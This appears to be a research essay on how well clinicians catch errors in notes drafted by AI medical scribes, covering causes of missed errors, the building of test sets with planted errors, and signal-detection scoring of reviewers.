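It isn't clear that errors in notes are rare enough for rarity to make clinicians miss them. AHRQ cites a finding that AI scribes introduced errors into 70% of notes. But some kinds of serious error can be rare even if small errors are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%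 of the time. A doctor might therefore correct misspelled drug names every day but miss the one note in a thousand that describes an examination that never happened. Researchers would not see this difference if they counted all errors together.

Some of these misses may come from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff report that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they catch many of their own misses if they can correct their answers. A doctor who signs a note and immediately realises the dose was wrong has made this kind of mistake, and a short period for undoing the signature might help.

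Haste can't be the whole explanation, though. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues achieved a similar improvement without more false alarms by scattering known targets through the task, but mainly for targets that resembled the added ones. Researchers who seed errors in drafts may therefore make reviewers more watchful for those same errors and raise the detection rate they are trying to measure.

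### Fading memory, hurry and lost practice

Detection may also depend on what the reviewer knows and how much time she has. A late review relies on a weaker memory of the visit, and using a scribe may weaken that memory further. AHRQ suggests this could happen because people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it (the generation effect), but it doesn't estimate how much doctors forget.

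Poor memory of the visit should reduce discrimination, especially for omissions, since the doctor might still question a false statement that conflicts with the rest of the note. A break won't restore her memory, but the transcript or recording could. Poor memory would lower detection over months only if she gradually waited longer to review her notes, so researchers should record the time between each visit and its review.

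If time pressure is the cause, doctors should miss more errors on busy days and fewer on quiet ones. A doctor short of time would probably still correct what she can see at a glance, but skip anything that requires her to open the record or think back through the visit. If a clinic fills the time an AI scribe saves with extra visits, detection could decline over months instead of dipping only on busy days. But less reading time doesn't always mean worse detection, as the breast-screening experts showed, so researchers need to measure both reading time and detection.

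Deskilling would take longer still. A doctor who rarely writes a note from scratch may lose some of her sense of what a good note contains. She would then become worse at telling errors from correct text in colleagues' notes as well as in AI drafts, especially when the errors are omissions or involve clinical judgement. Neither a holiday nor the discovery of a serious error would restore the skill, but practice without the draft might. Deskilling is the hardest of these explanations to separate from automation bias, because both develop slowly and might improve if the doctor wrote more notes herself. Testing her on colleagues' notes would help to tell them apart.

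### Why reviewers might get better

Reviewers could also improve with practice. A doctor who has corrected the same mistake 30 times knows where to look for it. *The vigilance decrement* recounts a 1961 symposium at which one participant reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false ones as they practised from one day to the next. Broadbent explained that they had become better at telling signals from non-signals, because a change in how readily they reported a signal would have moved both numbers in the same direction. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised for several hundred trials until they could detect the signals automatically. Their detection then stayed steady throughout the session.

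This kind of practice works best if the mistakes stay the same. A supplier may update a scribe several times a year, and each update can remove familiar errors and introduce new ones. Learning where to look may also not help with catching other errors. Becker and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that when one target appeared often, people looked more at objects resembling it but did not inspect more objects overall. A doctor who knows that her scribe records lung examinations that didn't happen may check that line every time and still not check the dose of lisinopril. Her overall detection rate could rise even if she got no better at catching the more dangerous error.

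Better drafts might also free attention for the difficult parts. The Indian ophthalmologists cut redundant detail more often than they corrected errors, so a more concise draft would have saved them a lot of editing. If attention is limited, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account assumes, a doctor could use some of the attention she saves on tidying to check facts, but she could equally give it to her next patient. Researchers could test this by planting the same serious errors in tidy and untidy versions of a draft and comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each.

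When errors are rare, some reviewers may flag more text. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the usual low-prevalence effect, a fall in hits and false alarms, with a different response, in which people widen their idea of a target as clear examples disappear. A doctor with excellent drafts might start to flag harmless wording. Her false-alarm rate would rise, whereas the low-prevalence effect predicts a fall.

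### The predictions side by side

The table applies these explanations to note review. The entries on timing and recovery for the vigilance decrement, and on flagging for the prevalence effect, come from experiments on other tasks. Most of the other entries, including nearly everything about omissions, are inferences that a study of note review would have to test.

| Explanation | When detection changes | Flags and discrimination | What should reverse the change | Errors most affected |
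|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Falls within a session, mostly in the first half hour | Fewer flags of every kind; perhaps some loss of discrimination | A break, an interruption or feedback | Omissions and false statements alike |
| Automation bias and complacency | Falls over weeks of good drafts; worse alongside other tasks | Fewer flags and poorer discrimination, only in text believed to be AI-written | Discovering a serious error; writing some notes without a draft | Plausible false statements, and omissions the reviewer doesn't look for |
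| Prevalence effect | Falls within days of first use, or after an update makes errors rarer | Fewer flags of every kind; discrimination mostly stable | More frequent errors of the same kind, but not rest | The rarest kinds |
| Fading memory | Falls as the delay between visit and review grows | Poorer discrimination | The transcript or recording | Omissions |
| Time pressure | Falls on busy days; over months if visits are added | Fewer flags; poorer discrimination where checking takes time | More time for each note | Omissions, and facts that need looking up |
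| Deskilling | Falls over months or years | Poorer discrimination, in colleagues' notes too | Practice without drafts | Omissions and errors of judgement |
| Learning | Rises over weeks of use | Better discrimination | An update that changes the scribe's typical mistakes | Familiar kinds |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and they may mask one another. Suppose a doctor sees patients from 9:00 to 5:00 and reviews the drafts from 5:30 to 6:30. If she reviews them in visit order, the first visit is more than eight hours old when she opens its draft, and the last is about an hour and a half old. Her memory of the visits gets fresher as she gets more tired, so her detection rate might stay level even though fatigue and forgetting are both causing her to miss errors. If she starts with the most recent visit and works backward, the two effects combine and could look like a steep vigilance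 decrement. Researchers can separate the effects by randomizing the review order and recording how long after each visit she opens its draft.

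## Building a set of notes with known errors

Testing any of these predictions requires notes with known errors. Researchers first need visits to check the notes against, and then an account of what each note should contain. Just changing the doses in AI drafts would be quick, but it would reveal little about how clinicians ordinarily review notes.

### Finding the visits

Recordings of real visits are the most realistic material but the hardest to get, because patients have to consent and health services often want recordings deleted soon after the clinician signs the note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025), who also led the patient-message experiment, instead used re-enactments of 11 real outpatient visits at MedStar Health, a health system in the Washington area. A senior physician edited transcripts of the original recordings into scripts with no identifying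 details. A researcher then read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the physician's, and a commercial AI scribe drafted a note from the conversation. Two residents read each script for each of two scribes, which produced 44 drafts.

Actors can also improvise from a case description. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used four cases from the Australian fellowship exam for general practitioners (GPs). The GPs saw a brief statement of each case five minutes before the visit, then questioned and examined the actor as they would a patient. A camera recorded the visit.

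Researchers can write whole visits, but these may be too tidy to produce a realistic number of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They found errors in 43% of the notes on mock consultations between UK clinicians and actors, but in only 18% and 14% of the notes on two groups of consultations they had written themselves, although the 18% group included details planted to cause errors.

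A team that hopes to share its notes should also read the suppliers' terms of service. Fox and colleagues published their evidence and methods but withheld the scribes' notes because of those terms.

### Deciding what each note should contain

The reference standard is the best available account of what the note should say. A clinician's own note is a poor choice for this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to Fox and colleagues' paper, describes a comparison of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same visits. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies were facts missing from the note. If these notes were the reference standard, a scribe that correctly recorded one of those facts would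 seem to have invented it.

A list of facts from the visit works better. For the same paper, the team used language models to extract a fact sheet from each transcript and check it. In a test on consultations the team had written themselves, the models recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. Researchers studying clinicians could start the same way, then have a clinician correct each sheet while listening to the audio.

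The audio matters because transcripts have gaps. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Because of that entry, a later doctor might have withheld aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The fact sheet should record that the answer was inaudible.

An audio recording can't always show whether a clinician examined the patient. In the hypothetical visit from earlier, the recording would sound much the same whether or not the doctor had listened to the patient's lungs. In the largest group of invented examinations that Fox and colleagues found, the transcripts did show that no examination took place. On one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the scribe's note had a physical-examination section describing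 the rash. For in-person visits, the team needs video or the clinician's own account, taken straight after the visit.

The clinician's account also covers reasoning that nobody spoke aloud. Foo and colleagues' raters marked down the GPs' own notes for hallucination because, under the rating scale, the contents had to be verifiable from a transcript. One note listed a liver function test when the GP had only said "let's get some blood tests done", though the GP presumably knew which tests to order. The fact sheet should include such facts but mark them as unspoken, since a scribe can't capture them and only the reviewer can add them. It should also draw on the patient's existing record, so that a drug the scribe copied from there doesn't count as an invention.

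### Agreeing on what counts as an error

In Biro's study, residents looked for errors in the drafts, then two reviewers independently sorted those errors by type and discussed any disagreements. The reviewers therefore never saw errors that the residents had missed. For a test set, it would be safer to have two clinicians independently check every note against the fact sheet and a third resolve any differences.

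Clinicians will often disagree about whether something is an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Asking clinicians to confirm a list of suspected errors doesn't solve this. Fox and colleagues had language models find errors, then asked two clinicians, one of whom had no other part in the study, to check the results. The clinicians confirmed 32 of the 33 suspected errors that the models had accepted, but also all 13 that the models had rejected. Those 13 may have been real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with any flag. Including some statements known to be correct in the list would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers should leave out errors that the clinicians still dispute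 after discussion, because a reviewer who lets one pass may have made a reasonable judgement.

The number of errors found depends heavily on how strictly they are defined. The models in Fox and colleagues' study flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each of these, a third decided when they disagreed, and 618 were left. The researchers repeated the check on a sample of 115 notes with one of the models, telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%.

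The notes that are supposed to be correct need repair too. If a team chose 100 drafts in which a strict count had found no errors, most would probably still contain something that a careful doctor would fix, and the team would wrongly record each fix as a false alarm. Repairing notes is slow, and 17 of the 98 clinician-written notes repaired in *LLM Judges* still failed the strictest check.

Graders need written definitions of severity. Without them, two language models graded the importance of the same details with agreement of 0.18, barely better than chance. With a written guide, agreement rose to 0.66, but the second test used a different pair of models and more details, so the guide may not explain the whole increase. Under the guide, an error is critical if it could plausibly change care or affect safety, supporting if it only makes the record worse, and peripheral if it has no plausible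 consequence. Two clinicians applied the guide to separate samples totaling 32 errors. They gave the same grade as the models for 25 errors and differed by one grade on the other seven.

### What scribes get wrong, and how often

Biro's residents found 127 errors in the 44 drafts. Of those drafts, 31 (70%) had at least one error, which is probably the source of AHRQ's 70% figure. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors but 54% of the other's, and another quarter of the second scribe's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. Researchers should therefore base the test set on errors from the scribe their reviewers use.

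Fox and colleagues found errors in 31% of 565 notes, and only 23% of those errors were omissions. Errors in allergies and medication were the largest group. One AI scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another note gave half the paracetamol dose the clinician had prescribed. Scribes also made up patients' names and recorded planned tests as already done. They had no access to patient records, which explains some of these errors. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with errors falls to 25%. The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of their own products in the study and published their instructions to the models.

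One of their findings is much like the lisinopril error. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded that the thumb splint was applied. The published lists of scribe errors had no category for treatments that a clinician mentions and then takes back. This happened in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is. It would still make a good planted error because the doctor remembers saying the words.

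Unlike the previous two studies, one led from the US Veterans Health Administration and published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* compared AI scribes with people. Researchers gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was in a back pain visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI scribes averaged 20.3, according to epocrates. NEJM Clinician adds that two visits included accented speech and that the speakers in another wore masks. A test set should include some notes drafted from difficult audio, since clinics are noisy and drafts from clear recordings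 may be unusually easy to review.

A preprint from Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, reports the opposite result. It compared AI notes that no clinician had reviewed with handwritten notes from the same 49 real encounters. The AI notes scored higher in 48 cases and tied in one. The handwritten notes had 131 omissions, compared with 15 in the AI notes. The numbers of hallucinations were almost equal, at 23 and 21, but 19 of those in the handwritten notes were of moderate severity, compared with one in the AI notes.

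| Study | Notes examined | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 44 drafts from two scribes | Errors found by residents | Errors in 70% of drafts |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three scribes | Errors that survived attempts to refute them | Errors in 31% of notes |
| *Annals* comparison | Notes by 11 scribes and 18 clinicians on five visits | Quality score out of 50 | Clinicians higher in all five cases |
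| Foo and colleagues | 20 notes by four scribes and two GPs | Quality score out of 50 | GPs 38, scribes 40 to 45; the difference could be chance |
| *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* | AI and handwritten notes on 49 encounters | Quality score and graded errors | AI higher in 48 cases |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies about the quality of clinicians' notes comes from the conditions in which the clinicians wrote them. Clinicians in the *Annals* study worked from recordings, without the constraints of an ordinary clinic. Those at Groote Schuur wrote by hand during real hospital work, and the GPs in Foo and colleagues' study typed their notes as part of the visit. An AI scribe can easily look worse when compared with unhurried clinicians than with busy ones.

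The definition of an error also affects the count. If researchers count everything in the recording that is missing from the note, a doctor who writes briefly will seem to omit a lot. If they count everything in the note that is missing from the recording, a doctor who examines in silence will seem to invent findings. At Groote Schuur, the invented findings in the handwritten notes included a "normal gait" that the clinician either hadn't tested or hadn't mentioned aloud. This comparison favors the scribe, which works only from the recording. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the scribe company Suki, reports hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Because the standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, Fox and colleagues suspect that the results reflect the standard as much as the scribe.

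Studies also differ in whether they count errors by sentence or by note. Fox and colleagues cite research that found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If those hallucinations fell at random, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one, even though 1.47% looks far safer than errors in 31% of notes. Omissions counted by note appeared at similar rates in two studies, in 15% of Fox and colleagues' notes and in 18% as reported by physicians in the Davis pilot.

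The software has also changed. Biro submitted his results in August 2024, while Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026. None of the three suppliers gave Fox and colleagues a version number, so even the 2026 results can't be tied to specific versions of the products.

Researchers can therefore use the published counts to choose which kinds of error to include, but the counts are a poor guide to how many of each. They should include enough of each kind to measure how often reviewers catch it. They can later estimate an overall detection rate by weighting the results by how often their own AI scribe makes each kind of error.

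### Natural errors or planted ones

Natural errors, which the AI scribe made itself, are realistic, but the serious ones may be too rare to study. If one draft in 50 describes an examination that never happened, a team would need about 400 drafts to collect eight examples, and its labellers might miss some. Seeded errors, which the team inserts, are easier to count and control, but they may not look like the scribe's mistakes. A good compromise is to copy a natural error from one visit's note into another's. The team can also leave a small batch of drafts unaltered, to check that reviewers catch natural errors about as often as seeded ones.

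Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) built *MEDEC*, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy or organism causing the disease. They made most of the texts from medical exam questions by writing either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story.

The other 488 texts were real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students put errors into half of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it.

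Two doctors then reviewed 569 of the texts. The first correctly judged whether a text had an error 80% of the time, and the second 72%. About half of the texts in the full test set had one. Their scores fell to 66% and 67% when they also had to identify the wrong sentence. On the hospital notes, the first doctor's score fell from 76% to 42%, which suggests that doctors can suspect a note is wrong without knowing where. *MEDEC* also tested language models, and in January 2025 the best of them detected errors less accurately than either doctor, but those models are now obsolete.

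The rule about contradictions makes each error easy to prove, since anyone can check it against the rest of the note. But it also gives the reviewer clues that a real scribe's error may lack. In the invented visit, for example, nothing else in the note contradicts 20 mg of lisinopril. With a recording and a fact sheet, researchers can prove an error without leaving such clues. *MEDEC* also has no omissions, so researchers can't use it to test whether a doctor notices a missing symptom.

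Deleting one sentence may not be enough to plant an omission, because the same fact can appear elsewhere in the note. *LLM Judges* found that 32% of the facts in its notes appeared in more than one place. Of its 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 succeeded. The others usually failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. If a researcher deletes breathlessness from the patient's history but the plan still mentions returning if it gets worse, an attentive reader can work out what is missing. Natural omissions can leave traces like this too, so a set can include omissions with and without traces, as long as the researchers label them.

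### A set of 140 notes

Suppose a team wants 40 notes with one seeded error each and 100 correct notes. It could start with drafts from 140 visits, correct them all against their fact sheets, and then, for each of the 40 errors, randomly choose a different note from the visits where that error makes sense. Random choice helps keep the notes with errors from being longer or more complicated than the correct ones. The team should also reword a sentence or two in the correct notes without changing the meaning, so that reviewers can't find the errors by looking for signs of editing.

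| Type of error | Could change care | Only makes the record worse | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8 | 8 | An allergy the patient mentioned; advice to stay off work |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8 | 4 | Half the prescribed dose; the wrong date for the first symptom |
| Hallucination | 8 | 4 | Clear lungs that nobody listened to; poor sleep that nobody mentioned |
| Total | 24 | 16 | |

Omissions are the largest group in the set because most published audits found them to be the most common error, and because the team needs to compare omissions that leave a trace with those that don't. The set excludes peripheral errors because a busy doctor could reasonably ignore them. More than half of the errors could change care, which is probably a higher share than in ordinary drafts, but these are the errors a study most needs to measure.

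About 29% of these notes contain an error, close to the 31% that Fox and colleagues found, though the trial's designers may want reviewers to see errors less often. Every number in the table divides evenly by four, so the team can split the set into four tests of 35 notes, each with 10 errors in the same proportions. A doctor can then take a different test each time they are assessed.

If the reviewers didn't conduct the visits themselves, they would have to watch or listen to recordings, and 35 ten-minute recordings would take almost six hours. The team would need shorter visits or several sittings per test.

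### How crude errors distort the result

Obvious errors, such as a 1,000 mg dose of lisinopril, are easy to plant and to catch, so including them can inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of those but only 40% of the plausible ones. They would catch 18 obvious errors and 8 plausible ones, or 65% of the total. If the scribe's natural errors are all plausible, the study would overstate detection by 25 percentage points.

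Crude errors can also hide a decline in detection. Suppose that six months later the reviewers catch only 30% of the plausible errors but still catch 90% of the crude ones. The total they catch falls from 26 to 24, or from 65% to 60%. A set with only plausible errors would have shown a fall from 40% to 30%, which is twice as large and much easier to distinguish from chance.

The team can find crude errors in advance by trying the set on a dozen clinicians who won't take part in the main study, giving them about as much time as they would have in practice. If all 12 catch an error, it is probably too easy. If none do, it may be realistically hard, or the answer key may be wrong, so someone should check it against the recording, along with any statement in a "correct" note that several clinicians flag. The team can also ask the clinicians to guess which errors were planted, and revise the planted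 errors if the clinicians can tell them from natural ones.

A pilot of this size can only sort errors roughly into easy, medium and hard. If 6 of 12 clinicians catch an error, the true detection rate could be from about 21% to 79%. Rough sorting is still enough to avoid putting most of the easy errors in one of the four tests. That imbalance could make detection seem to rise or fall when only the notes had changed.

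### Replacing errors as scribes change

The errors in a set built from last year's mistakes gradually come to look crude as drafting software improves. Reviewers used to fluent drafts would immediately notice the garbled phrases that dictation software produced in 2016. If a supplier stops its software from recording examinations that never took place, reviewers may stop checking for them, and a test full of such errors would no longer reflect their work. Doctors may also remember particular errors from an earlier test or discuss them with colleagues.

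The team should therefore collect new drafts whenever the scribe changes noticeably, label them by the same rules, and plant errors like the ones found in them. But if the team replaces every error between two tests, it can't tell whether a lower catch rate means the reviewers got worse or the errors got harder to catch. To find out, it can give the old and new errors together to clinicians who have seen neither. If those clinicians catch 50% of the old errors and 40% of the new ones, a similar drop among the study's reviewers is probably due to the harder errors.

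## Scoring what reviewers catch, miss and wrongly flag

A clinician's review of a note from such a set has four possible outcomes. If the note contains an error, she either flags it (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). If the note is correct, she either flags it (a false alarm) or passes it (a correct rejection). Her detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of notes with errors that she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct notes that she flags.

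The catch rate and the false-alarm rate can each mislead on their own, because a clinician could catch every error by flagging every note, or avoid false alarms by signing everything unread. Combining the results into a percentage of correct judgements doesn't help much, because a clinician who signed 40 wrong notes and 100 correct ones unread would still score 71%.

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 untrained people judged whether difficult pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners wrongly declared a match for 12% of the pairs that came from different fingers, compared with 52% for the untrained people. Scoring only the matching pairs would have made the benefit of training look small, because the examiners recognised 77% of them and the untrained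 people 70%.

### Noticing, correcting and signing

A flag shows only that the reviewer suspected something, so researchers can ask her to mark the doubtful passage, say briefly what is wrong with it, and then edit the note as she would before signing. They can then score whether she noticed the error, whether she corrected it properly, and whether it is still in the signed note.

The answers can differ. In the hypothetical visit, the doctor might see that 20 mg of lisinopril is wrong but wrongly change it to 5 mg, the patient's old dose. She might notice a doubtful statement and leave it, as one of the Indian ophthalmologists did with the advice on washing hair. Or she might delete the invented lung examination to shorten the note, without noticing that it was an error.

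Suppose a reviewer checks 40 notes, each containing one error, and notices 28 of the errors. She corrects 24 of them, replaces two with different errors and leaves two alone. She also happens to delete one of the 12 errors she didn't notice. Her detection rate is 70%, but she has properly corrected only 60% of the errors, and 15 of the 40 notes are still wrong when she signs them. Researchers studying declining vigilance mainly need the detection rate, but the risk to patients depends on how many signed notes are still wrong. Researchers should also count any errors she adds to notes that were correct.

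A flag should count as a hit only if it points to the error. Otherwise, a reviewer who objects to a correct sentence gets credit for catching an invented examination two lines below. This matters in practice, since one of the doctors who reviewed the *MEDEC* hospital notes did far worse when required to identify the sentence containing the error.

### Discrimination and reluctance to flag

Signal detection theory can combine the hit and false-alarm rates. It assumes that the reviewer feels some suspicion about every note, and more on average about wrong notes than correct ones. The levels of suspicion overlap because some errors look harmless and some correct statements look odd. The reviewer flags a note if her suspicion passes a threshold.

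In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for using the theory to study people who check AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments in which people checked information that AI had extracted. Changing how the information was presented affected how well they detected errors.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas that matter here:

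d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 10% becomes about −1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between a reviewer's average suspicion of wrong notes and of correct ones. It is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is her threshold for flagging a note. It is 0 if she favours neither answer, and positive if she is reluctant to flag.

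Suppose a reviewer checks the 140 notes at the start of a study and catches 28 of the 40 errors, while wrongly flagging 10 of the 100 correct notes. Her hit rate of 0.70 converts to a z of 0.52, and her false-alarm rate of 0.10 converts to a z of −1.28. Her d′ is the first z minus the second, which is about 1.81 when calculated from the unrounded values, and her c is about 0.38. Months later, on a set of equal difficulty, she catches only 20 errors. How to interpret this drop depends on how many correct notes she wrongly flags the second time.

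| | At the start | Later, with fewer false alarms | Later, with as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 40) | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct notes flagged (of 100) | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| All notes judged correctly | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 1.88 | 1.28 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Expected success at picking the wrong note from a pair | 90% | 91% | 82% |

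If her false alarms fell to 3, she tells wrong notes from correct ones as well as before but flags fewer notes. If they stayed at 10, her discrimination has fallen. The last row uses d′ to estimate how often she would correctly identify the wrong note if she saw one wrong and one correct note together. To calculate it, we divide d′ by the square root of 2 and convert the result back into a proportion.

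The value of c also rises in the last column, although the reviewer hasn't become more cautious with correct notes. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two groups of notes. If errors now arouse less suspicion, that midpoint moves towards the correct notes while her threshold stays the same. Researchers who reported only c might conclude that she had become reluctant to flag notes, so they should always publish the two rates as well.

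Either way, patients are exposed to more errors. Even if the reviewer properly corrects everything she notices, 20 errors now reach the record instead of 12. In the first case, the percentage of correct judgements would barely change, because seven fewer false alarms almost make up for eight more misses.

The two cases need different remedies, though. If the reviewer lowered her threshold until she caught 28 errors again, she would wrongly flag only about 9 correct notes in the first case, but about 22 in the second. Reminders of the harm a missed error can do, or feedback on known errors, might therefore be enough in the first case. In the second, she needs something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as the transcript, an earlier review or more time.

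Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion for calling an item faulty has changed. Managers adopted remedies that would have failed if the inspectors had become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe radiologists who learned that some of their disagreements came from using different criteria. The radiologists were then told to look through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. A clinician could review drafts the same way, first marking anything even slightly doubtful and then checking only those passages against the transcript.

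### What can go wrong with the formulas

Estimates from a single reviewer are imprecise, even with 140 notes. *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices* (Suero, Privado and Botella, 2017) compares three ways of estimating the uncertainty in d′ and c. By a standard approximation, each d′ in the second case has a standard error of about 0.27, so chance could easily explain the fall from 1.81 to 1.28. A study of discrimination will therefore need results from many reviewers. The rise in c from 0.38 to 0.94 in the first case is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about 2.7 times its standard error.

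Shorter tests also make it more likely that a rate will be exactly 0 or 1, and the formulas then fail because z is infinite. A reviewer with a true false-alarm rate of 3% who sees 25 correct notes has a 47% chance of flagging none of them. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct notes, before calculating the rates. Some statisticians recommend doing this for every reviewer, even those without extreme rates. Another fix changes only the extreme rates, but Stanislaw and Todorov report that it biases the estimate of discrimination and may work less well than the first.

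Neither fix makes a short test precise. If a reviewer catches 5 of 10 errors and flags none of 25 correct notes, the first fix gives a d′ of about 2.07. If she flags one correct note, d′ drops to 1.57, which would look like nearly as large a loss as the one in the last column of the table.

A decline in detection is also harder to explain when reviewers make few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that if people make almost no false alarms at the start, the false alarm rate has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of discrimination. This could well happen with clinicians if researchers ask them to flag only definite errors. Asking them to flag anything they would want to check should produce more false alarms and make the two explanations easier to separate.

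The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong notes as among correct ones. This is doubtful for clinical notes, because their errors range from absurd doses to plausible ones. Suppose the standard deviation of suspicion is 1.5 times as large among wrong notes, and the reviewer starts with the same 70% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate. If she raises her threshold until her false-alarm rate is 3%, her detection rate falls to about 55% and her calculated d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.01. She would seem better at telling wrong notes from correct ones, although only her willingness to flag has changed.

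Ratings can reveal this, but yes-or-no answers can't. The reviewer rates each note from 1 (certainly correct) to 6 (certainly wrong). Researchers first treat every rating above 1 as a flag and calculate the hit and false-alarm rates, then do the same for every rating above 2, and so on. The five pairs of rates form a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without requiring equal variation. Guessing would give an area of about 0.5, and perfect discrimination an area of 1. Robson and colleagues caution that such ratings may not match the choices examiners have in ordinary casework. They also don't match the choice clinicians have, which is to sign a note or change it, so researchers should record the edits as well.

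### Several errors in a note, and errors with no location

The 140 notes contain at most one error each, but real drafts can contain several. If a reviewer corrects a misspelled name but misses a wrong dose, scoring by note would count the review as a success because the reviewer flagged the note. Researchers can instead divide each note into single-fact statements and score every statement as right or wrong.

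Scoring by statement instead of by note changes d′ a great deal. If the 140 notes have 40 statements each, there are 5,600 statements, 40 of them wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches 28 of the errors and flags 10 correct statements, each in a different note. Scored by note, her d′ is 1.81. Scored by statement, the same review has a false-alarm rate of only 0.18% and a d′ of about 3.44. The d′ from a study that scores statements therefore can't be compared with the d′ from one that scores notes, and a team measuring change has to use the same unit throughout.

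Statements in the same note aren't independent either. Once a reviewer spots one invented finding, she may check the rest of the note more closely. If researchers treat all 5,600 judgements as separate, they will overstate how precisely they have measured her discrimination. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains how to fit the theory as a regression, which can account for the grouping of statements within notes and notes within reviewers. The regression can also relax the assumption of equal variation.

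Omissions don't fit into statement scoring, because there is no sentence to flag. For each note, researchers could ask the reviewer whether anything important is missing and, if so, what. She scores a hit if she names the missing fact, and a false alarm if she names something that the note already includes or that never came up in the visit. The false-alarm rate for omissions is the share of complete notes in which she reports something missing. Adding a harmless detail that a colleague might have left out shouldn't count against her.

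Showing the doctor a list of facts from the visit and asking which are missing from the note would be easier, but she would no longer have to recall those facts unprompted, which is the hardest part of the task. A doctor who has forgotten the patient's breathlessness may remember it when she sees it on the list. The list would be a useful check on her memory if she saw it only after she had finished reviewing the note.

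### Which errors get through

An overall detection rate can hide poor detection of a serious type of error. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. But in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which used 100 reports with 64 errors, two residents caught only 39% and 28% of the left-right mix-ups. A language model caught 94% of these, so most could probably be found from the text. The readers and reports differed between the studies, and the estimates for the two residents are rough, but a hospital would want to know separately how often reviewers miss mistakes about which side of the body to treat.

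Totals can also hide a change over time. Suppose a reviewer first catches 8 of 16 omissions, 9 of 12 inaccuracies and 11 of 12 hallucinations. A few months later she catches 5 omissions, 11 inaccuracies and all 12 hallucinations. Her total is 28 both times, but she may have learned to recognize the scribe's usual false statements while paying less attention to what is missing.

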